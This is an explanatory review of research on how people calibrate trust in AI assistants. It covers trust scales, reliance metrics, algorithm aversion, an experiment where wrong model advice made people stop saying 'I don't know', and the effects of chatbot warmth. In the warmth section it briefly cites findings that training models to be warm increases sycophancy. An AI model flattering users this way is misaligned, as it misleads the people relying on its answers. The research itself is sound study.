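# How fast people calibrate their trust in AI assistants, and what speeds miscalibration

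## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that answers questions or gives advice. Its users have to decide how much to rely on its answers, usually without checking them. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is. People who trust it too much act on wrong answers, and people who trust it too little reject correct ones. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same problem with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers since the 1980s, and much of the vocabulary now applied to assistants comes from that work.

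In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) had 385 adults in the United Kingdom each read a description of a real patient's symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment within the next few days, and care at home. Participants then read advice on the same case, written by OpenAI's o3 model, and chose again. Someone who first chose care at home might then read that the symptoms call for the emergency room. Without medical training or a record of how the model does on such cases, that person can only guess whether the advice is better than their own judgement. Ignoring correct advice may delay treatment, but following wrong advice can also be dangerous. Kopka and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning after following advice on cutting down salt.

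### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Later surveys still use this definition. Relying on an assistant means accepting its answer or acting on it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

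Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the assistant. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues use accuracy to illustrate the difference. A model's ability to produce accurate text is part of its trustworthiness, while a user's belief that it will do so is part of the user's trust. They use a third term, perceived trustworthiness, for the user's judgement of the model's qualities, because a person can think well of a system and still hold back from using it.

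Trust and reliance could differ in the symptom case. Someone who has little trust in the assistant might still follow its advice to go to the emergency room, because a wasted trip is less harmful than a missed heart attack. Neither their low trust nor their high reliance would be a mistake.

Studies of language models find the same separation between stated trust and reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in a model's answer about scholarly papers beside the evidence for them. Compared with a plain interface, it lowered participants' stated trust in the model by a moderate amount (0.44 standard deviations) but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest change in behaviour. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts above AI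 systems as sources of knowledge but relied more on the AI systems, because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between a questionnaire score for trust and the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, which means that trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the advice.

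### Lee and See's model, misuse and disuse

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's level of trust matches the system's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and what Lee and See call distrust lies below it.

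Resolution concerns the slope of trust against capability, and it is poor when a wide range of real capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of geography questions and 55% of questions about drug interactions, and a user who asks equally many of each expects it to be right 75% of the time on both. That expectation is correct on average but useless for deciding which answers to check. Resolution also applies to single answers within a subject, where a user whose trust has good resolution accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

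Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts an assistant to different degrees for different functions, and might let it translate a letter but not cite case law. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes as the assistant's capability changes from moment to moment, for instance after a company replaces the model behind the same chat window. A person with low temporal specificity adjusts only to long-run changes.

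How well people's trust is calibrated also depends on what they base it on. Lee and See divide the bases of trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one from another, so a run of good performance suggests to them that the process is sound. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. As Kopka and colleagues point out, lay users of a health assistant usually know nothing about its developer, data or algorithm, so they have to rely mainly on what they can see in the conversation.

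Before Lee and See's model, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had named the failures that follow when trust is a poor fit for the automation. They used *misuse* for overreliance, which leads people to monitor automation badly or let it bias their decisions, and *disuse* for neglecting or underusing it. They traced much disuse to false alarms. When the dangerous condition is rare, even a sensitive alarm is usually false when it sounds, and operators learn to ignore it. They also used *abuse* for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its navigation system failed and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

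Misuse and disuse describe how a person uses a system as a whole. For assistants, it is more useful to assess reliance one answer at a time. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. A person can do both in one conversation.

In a 2015 review of experiments on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into three layers by source. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) still uses these layers as a starting point for research on chatbots. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with the task, the risk and the person's state at the time. Learned trust comes from experience, and Hoff and Bashir split it into what a person learns before using a system, such as its reputation, and what changes as they use it. So a good deal of trust is already in place before the first answer. According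 to work that Lee and See review, disposition matters most while the situation is ambiguous and less as experience builds up.

People who are disposed to trust automation can still be well calibrated. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The experimenters had expected the opposite. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people adjust better to what a system can and cannot do.

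### Questionnaires

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on calibration and found 16 studies that used the same questionnaire, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000. Participants rate its twelve statements from 1 to 7. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) applied the questionnaire to a language model, where participants rated statements such as "The system is deceptive", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". In some of the other studies Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, researchers wrote a single question of their own, which interrupts people less but measures trust less reliably.

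According to Kopka and colleagues, the older scale tends to produce overly positive ratings, its items fall into two groups (trust and distrust) although its makers intended one, and its wording isn't tailored to any particular use. For example, a patient reading advice about a rash has little basis for saying whether the system behaves in an underhanded manner.

Scales made for language models are meant to do better, and they measure rather different things. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and produced a six-item scale with two groups of items, "closeness" and "reliance". The closeness items cover feelings, including sharing worries with the model and feeling dismay without it, while the reliance items cover judgements of its usefulness and dependability.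 Respondents who had used a language model scored about twice as high as those who never had (14.55 against 7.42). Reliance here is a self-reported attitude, so a high score does not show that a person accepts many of the model's answers. The two groups of items were also very hard to separate statistically, as their underlying factors had a correlation of 0.94 in the confirmatory analysis.

Yankouskaya and colleagues built an eight-item scale, the PT-LLM-8, and tested it on 752 frequent or dependent users in the United Kingdom in 2025. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much they trust the model they use most to give accurate information, keep their data secure, avoid harmful content, comply with the law, and be fair, robust, transparent and accountable. The items had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version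 of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) used a matching eight-item scale with an alpha of 0.88. But only one of the eight items measures trust in accuracy, so someone's total could rise because they came to believe that the company looks after their data, with no change in how often they think the answers are right.

The TAIGHA scale, which Kopka and colleagues tested in their experiment, is narrower. Its ten items, five on trust and five on distrust, refer to the piece of advice the person has just read. One is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice." Among the 146 participants whose first choice had differed from the advice, the trust score correlated at 0.35 with switching to it. The correlation was 0.24 for the older twelve-item scale and only 0.07 for a measure of general propensity to trust technology. This ranking makes sense, since questions closer to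 the decision should predict it better. But it is not very secure, because the 95% intervals for the first two correlations overlap (0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39). Even the TAIGHA trust score leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in switching unexplained.

None of these scores can show by itself whether trust is calibrated, because a comfort rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of correct answers. Researchers have to relate the scores to the system's actual reliability. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, most do so by giving one group a reliable system and another an unreliable one, then checking that the first group trusts more. This test only compares the groups, so the study would count as a success even if both trusted far too much. Some researchers instead correlate trust with reliability as the reliability varies. This comes closer to measuring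 resolution, but it can miss overreaction in a person whose trust swings wildly with every change.

A simpler remedy is to ask people what percentage of answers they expect to be right, which puts trust on the same scale as accuracy. Studies of stated confidence similarly compare a user's confidence with the model's.

### Measures of behaviour

The alternative is to watch what people do. In most such experiments, as in the symptom study, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step design in 20. The main measures are simple ratios.

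| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (or agreement fraction) | Final answers that match the assistant's ÷ all answers |
| Switch fraction | Moves to the assistant's answer ÷ all cases of initial disagreement |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers given |
| Under-reliance rate | Right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given |
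| Relative AI reliance | Moves to right advice ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right |
| Relative self-reliance | Refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong |

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret, because agreement is not evidence of reliance when the person already held the assistant's answer. In the symptom experiment, Kopka and colleagues had to exclude 239 of the 385 participants when they measured reliance, because those participants had not initially disagreed with the advice. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses it and also measures how often the final answer is correct in those cases.

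Weight of advice suits questions with numerical answers. If someone guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, is advised that it has 600,000, and settles on 500,000, they have moved halfway to the advice and the weight is 0.5. The ratio can take extreme values when the first guess is close to the advice. A person who starts at 598,000 and ends at 590,000 gets a weight of −4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies the usual fixes, dropping rounds where the gap between guess and advice is small (under five units) and clipping the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. Whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad depends on how accurate the advice was compared with the person's own guess.

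The acceptance rate, the switch fraction and the weight of advice don't account for whether the advice was right. Over-reliance and under-reliance rates do, but published figures need careful reading because their denominators differ. The over-reliance rate in the table divides the errors people accepted by all the errors the assistant made. Raees and Papangelis's formula counts only people who began with the right answer and changed to a wrong one, and divides by all cases of initial disagreement. It therefore doesn't count a person who shared the assistant's mistake from the start as over-relying. Two studies may both report over-reliance of 20% but be measuring quite different behaviour.

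In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two stricter measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which count only the cases where the person and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right. They exclude agreement because, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes, a person who follows correct advice may simply have held the same opinion already, rather than recognised the advice as good. Half of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this approach or a similar one. It discards a lot of data and requires an initial answer from the person.

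That requirement fits everyday use badly, because people often ask an assistant when they have no answer of their own. *Verification Without Distrust* points out that they also seldom just accept or reject a reply, and instead rephrase the question, ask for a correction, and combine pieces of several replies. Logs of real conversations capture this behaviour, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they reveal little about users' beliefs or later decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) adds that for health questions it can be hard to say what appropriate reliance would be. The ratios therefore come mainly from tasks with a known answer, and from lay participants or crowd workers with little at stake, who made up the sample in 20 of the 22 experiments.

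Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that people may accept an answer to save themselves work. People may also accept more answers on a hard task without trusting the assistant more. In experiments on feedback, what people report can differ from what they do. Reliance is what matters for practical harm, because people aren't harmed by an attitude they never act on, but explaining the harm requires looking at both reliance and trust.

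### What speed can mean

To measure how fast people calibrate their trust, researchers must choose a unit, such as answers, sessions or weeks, and decide when trust counts as calibrated. A person can see twenty answers in fifteen minutes in a laboratory or over two months at home. Over two months, they may forget earlier answers or hear other people's opinions, and the company may change the model.

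How quickly people appear to calibrate their trust depends on the endpoint used. Researchers can measure the time until a person's reliance stops changing, or the time until it comes near the assistant's real accuracy. Reliance can stop changing quickly without ever coming near that accuracy. For example, a user may decide after three good answers to accept everything. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, that user's reliance has settled 30 percentage points too high.

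Chance limits how fast users can calibrate their trust. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, its errors are independent, and users find out the truth after every answer. After five answers, about one user in six will have seen five right answers, and about one in six will have seen two or fewer. Neither group has made an error of reasoning. Estimating the assistant's accuracy to within five percentage points, at the 95% confidence level, takes about 320 answers. Anyone who settles on a firm level of trust after a handful of answers is therefore relying on something other than the track record, or drawing a strong conclusion from a small sample.

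Few studies have followed reliance long enough to observe either endpoint. Raees and Papangelis describe how reliance develops over time as under-explored, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed.

### Why a matching average is not enough

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. An assistant answers 20 questions and gets 14 right, an accuracy of 70%. User A accepts 13 of the 14 right answers and 5 of the 6 wrong ones. User B accepts 10 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. User C accepts all of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

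| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Over-reliance rate | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| Under-reliance rate | 7% | 29% | 0% |
| Good decisions (right accepted or wrong rejected) | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

B accepts 71% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, so B barely distinguishes between them. Someone who accepted 70% of answers at random would do almost the same, accepting 9.8 right answers and 4.2 wrong ones on average. Judged by acceptance rate alone, however, A relies too much and B is perfectly calibrated, with the same rate as C, who makes no mistakes.

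B even makes fewer good decisions than A. But A would have done equally well by accepting all 20 answers without reading them, so the result doesn't show that A has good judgment. Accepting every answer scores fairly well when most of them are right.

Whether A or B does better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A accepts five wrong answers and rejects one right one, while B makes four mistakes of each kind. If both kinds are equally harmful, A does better. B does better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for drug doses but probably isn't for film recommendations.

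With so few wrong answers, one different choice by A would change the over-reliance rate by 17 points. In a real study, researchers would need many more wrong answers per person, or many more people, to conclude that A and B differ.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. In its experiment, adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised "appropriate reliance", the overall share of good decisions, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The explanations made participants somewhat readier to accept advice, but not measurably better at telling which advice to accept. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most of the advice is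 right, accepting more of it raises the overall score even if calibration has not improved.

To measure how fast people calibrate, a researcher has to record separately how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones as they gain experience with the assistant. If both rates move towards 70% for an assistant that is right 70% of the time, the user has learned its average accuracy but not which answers to doubt.

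## How much people trust an assistant before it has a record

People already have expectations of an assistant when they first open it. Because they have no track record to judge it by, their initial trust has to come from their beliefs about machines in general, the product's reputation, their experience with similar products, or the answer itself.

Mary Dzindolet and others argued in 2002 and 2003 that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, an expectation since known as the perfect automation schema. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) gave students at Cameron University an automated aid to help them find camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers explained why it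 might err.

What people hear beforehand also affects their trust. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, found that drivers adjusted their trust to the information they received before and during the first drive. Malfunctions temporarily lowered their trust, unless they had learned about the system's limits in advance.

People can trust a product that has no record of its own if they are familiar with similar products. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, give the example of weather forecasts, which most people readily accept from a computer model because such models have been widely used for decades. Fashion advice from an algorithm has no such history. Familiarity may also increase trust in assistants. People in De Duro and colleagues' survey who had used a language model trusted such models more, although trust may also have led people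 to use them.

A general readiness to trust technology seems to matter less. In Kopka and colleagues' symptom experiment, it barely predicted who switched to the AI's advice.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have disagreed about whether people initially trust machines more or less than they trust other people. Much of the dispute is about two papers whose results are easier to reconcile than their opposite-sounding titles suggest.

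*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data to forecast how well business students would do. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data, and participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's (their own or, in one study, another participant's). Before choosing, each participant saw how the model had performed, how the human had performed, both, or neither.

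Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Betting on the model would have earned them more, because the human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% more in forecasts about airline passengers. In three of the four studies that compared these groups, the effect was still statistically significant among people who had seen the model beat the human.

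On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who had seen no results gave average confidence ratings of 3.04 to 3.75 for the model across studies, and 2.70 to 3.11 for the human. They began with more trust in the model, but ratings a little above the midpoint hardly suggest that they expected near-perfection. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up paper by Dietvorst and his co-authors, discusses an older proposal by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn that people assume an algorithm must err but think a human could get everything right. The ratings fit badly with that proposal too.

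Logg and colleagues studied people who had no performance data, using the same two-step design as the symptom experiment. Everyone in an experiment saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% if it was labelled as coming from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of song rankings, and 38% and 26% for predictions of whether two strangers would be attracted to each other. Researchers who study judgement and decision-making tried to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and they expected people to prefer the human advice.

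Participants relied less on algorithms when the alternative was their own judgment or when they were experts. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% preferred the algorithm over themselves. Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 American national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

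Both papers are therefore consistent with people trusting algorithms fairly readily until they see the algorithms fail. The size of the error also matters, since *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller.

Having seen errors doesn't explain every conflicting result, because people also consider some tasks unsuitable for a machine. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27, a small effect). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50, a medium effect). According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for sales forecasts but humans for skin cancer diagnosis. AI diagnoses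 skin cancer at least as well as people do, but patients want someone to consider their individual case.

The first condition nearly restates that people prefer whatever they think works better. The second is more informative because it means that accuracy alone may not persuade people. An assistant answers both kinds of question in the same window, so the same user might trust it too much about historical dates and too little about a rash.

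A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a slight average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) across 440 effect sizes. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. An average over two decades of experiments does little to predict how someone will approach a current assistant.

People can also prefer an algorithm to a person and still trust the algorithm too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person. To be as accurate as possible, they should have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, but on average they moved only 34% of the way toward it.

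### Wrong answers to questions people cannot answer

In all the experiments by Logg and colleagues that measured the weight of advice, participants gave their own estimate before they saw any advice. People without an answer of their own could instead say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how having an AI answer available affects that choice.

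In five experiments with 3,132 people, each participant was given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from the company StepFun, though they never saw its name.

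The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to invent them. The advice was wrong almost every time, so following it nearly always led to a mistake. This matters for interpreting the results, because following advice is usually sensible when the adviser is usually right.

In the first experiment, participants could query the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later experiments used stored answers, three for each question. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Participants had to ask for the advice in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last.

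| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: on request, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: on request, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: on request, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
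| 3: on request, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: displayed, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: displayed, payment for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, participants almost stopped answering "I don't know." Average accuracy among those who weren't paid for accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. If the advice had only replaced blanks and wild guesses, accuracy would have stayed roughly level, so some participants must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right.

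Two of the 18 stored answers, a white football kit and a green turtle, match answers the researchers listed as acceptable. Someone who copied the advice every time would therefore have scored about 11% at most, and participants who weren't paid for accuracy scored between 7% and 11%. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how often people followed the advice, but near-total copying would produce scores in this range.

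Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Unpaid participants' average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, even though they got fewer answers right with AI. Press coverage combined the most striking numbers. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. That is the largest gap in any of the five experiments, and it comes from a different experiment than the confidence figures.

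Whether participants had to ask for the advice made little difference. Experiments 3 and 4 were otherwise identical, and unpaid participants answered "I don't know" 2% of the time when they had to ask and 1% when the advice appeared automatically. Accuracy was slightly lower with displayed advice (7% against 11%), though the two samples were recruited separately. One reason for the similarity is that participants usually asked, with unpaid participants requesting advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions in experiment 2 and 5.27 in experiment 3. In most cases, then, people had read an answer, although Marcoccia and colleagues describe the effect as one of merely having access to AI.

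Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. They asked for advice less often (4.93 and 4.53 times out of six) and got more answers right. In experiments 3 and 4 they also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people more willing to decline to answer, and that AI advice would weaken this effect. They did not find that AI advice weakened it in any of the three experiments.

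Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. By that standard, participants with AI answered far too often. In experiment 4, those paid for accuracy got about 14% of the questions right and 79% wrong, for an average loss of 39 cents over six questions. Participants without AI lost about 4 cents.

Trust in AI may not have caused all of this. When a wrong answer carries no penalty, even someone who doubts a suggestion does better to write it down than to leave a blank. The confidence ratings and the paid participants' losses are better evidence that people believed the advice. The experiments had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so they can't show whether the effect is specific to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once an answer was there,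 or took the AI's fluency as a sign that the answer was right.

They present the result as the reverse of the usual finding, in which people move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. But people in those studies usually have an estimate of their own to defend, while participants in the film experiments could read the advice before they had settled on anything. This could explain much of the difference between the weak influence of advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments and its strong influence here.

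### Does advice count for more when it comes first?

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how the order of information affects product ratings in a shopping experiment. It showed 278 people in the United States four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a final time after seeing the other source. The researchers edited real summaries to make positive and negative versions, and chose positive or negative sets of reviews, so that the two sources sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted.

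The AI summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.89 points in the summary's direction on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews, and by 0.39 points when they saw it afterwards. The difference was nearly the same for ratings of how likely they were to buy. A negative summary shown first moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one by only 0.3, perhaps partly because the seller's description had left less room for ratings to rise.

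The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came before or after the AI summary, but the summary had less influence when it came second. So people weren't simply giving more weight to whatever came first. When the two sources conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. The summary may reasonably lose influence in second place, because it is meant to condense reviews and someone who has just read four of them has less to learn from it. The result supports the narrower claim that an AI summary has the most influence on people who haven't yet seen the material it summarizes. Amazon and Google usually put their summaries above that material.

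Participants also underestimated the summary's effect. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. A person's stated distrust of AI therefore only weakly predicts how much AI will influence them. Because the products had no correct rating, the experiment can't show whether people relied on the summaries too much.

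### What initial trust is reasonable

High initial trust can be reasonable. New users have no experience with an assistant, but they can draw on other people's, which has been fairly good for simple factual questions. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes the startup Oumi's tests of the AI answers at the top of Google's search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. The answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

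These figures are approximate. Google objected that the test set contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for, and Oumi used another AI system to mark the answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the test doesn't show whether ordinary search results would have served people better. Still, someone who expected a current assistant to answer about nine in ten simple factual questions correctly would not be far off, and expecting only half would be trusting it too little.

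How much to rely on such an answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an answer has a 91% chance of being right, acting on it is better than ignoring it unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than about ten times the benefit of a right one.

But 91% is an average over many questions. Suppose nine in ten questions are common ones, which an assistant answers correctly 97% of the time, and the rest are obscure ones, which it answers correctly 37% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 91%, but a user who expects 91% on every question will overestimate its accuracy on the obscure ones by 54 percentage points. People may also save obscure questions for the assistant because they can't answer them any other way. If half of a user's questions are obscure, the assistant will be right only 67% of the time for that user.

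The film experiments show how this can happen to sensible people. An average confidence of 76 out of 100 was far too high for this model on these six questions, though it would have been modest for an assistant that is right on nine questions in ten. The choice of assistant also mattered. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models often answered correctly, although all three got the character's vehicle wrong.

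Users have few ways to tell in advance which questions an assistant is likely to get wrong, because how hard a question is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. According to The Star, Google's AI answer correctly linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction. Google's standard warning that AI can make mistakes appears under every answer, so it can lower overall trust but can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Following the links doesn't always settle the matter either, since 56% of the correct answers in Oumi's February test linked to pages that did not fully support them.

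## Warmth and a human manner

Users who can't tell which questions an assistant will get wrong may judge its answers by its manner. An assistant can sound friendly, express sympathy, refer to itself as "I", speak aloud or reply conversationally. People judge one another partly by such features, and researchers have begun to test whether these features also raise trust in assistants.

### Why warmth suggests good intent

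According to the stereotype content model, developed by the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, people judge one another mainly on warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (the ability to get things done). In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) apply this idea to language models, defining a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent.

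People also apply social habits to machines. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found that people were polite to computers, though they denied it. Participants rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Those computers only displayed plain text, so an assistant that chats and jokes gives people much more to respond to.

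Between people, warmth is a reasonable though imperfect sign of honesty, because someone who wishes you well has less reason to deceive you. But most of an assistant's wrong answers are mistakes rather than lies, and friendliness doesn't prevent mistakes. In Lee and See's terms, warmth is evidence about a system's purpose, not its performance. Even about purpose it is weak evidence, since a company may make its product sound friendly just to bring customers back.

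### Effects on stated trust

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, compared the effects of warmth, competence and empathy. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each participant had 18 exchanges with it.

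For 58 participants, the researchers used prompts to set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in perceived human-likeness |
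|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | none detected |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | none detected | +0.49 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. This is encouraging for calibration because it suggests people don't simply trust the nicest chatbot. Warmth added about the same amount of trust at every level of competence, so it could not make up for a chatbot's apparent incompetence.

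Raising warmth from minimal to medium produced nearly all of its effect on trust, and raising it from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. Cognitive empathy followed the same pattern. A curt assistant may therefore lose some trust, but an effusive one seems to gain little over a merely pleasant one. The results also suggest that showing an understanding of someone's worry raises trust, while claiming to share it only makes the chatbot seem more human.

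Participants encountered all nine versions in one session, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to someone using one assistant. The researchers also measured only opinions, not whether the chatbot's answers were right or whether anyone would have acted on them. Kadambi and colleagues report stronger effects for personal topics such as relationships, but no difference between pairs of topics remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

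### Effects on accepting answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth changes which answers people accept. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions about easily confused facts. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants is better known. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong.

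The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one used a friendlier style, with emojis, an offer to explore the topic further and the opening "Amazing question!" The experiment therefore tested warmth and praise together. Participants could question the chatbot or search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

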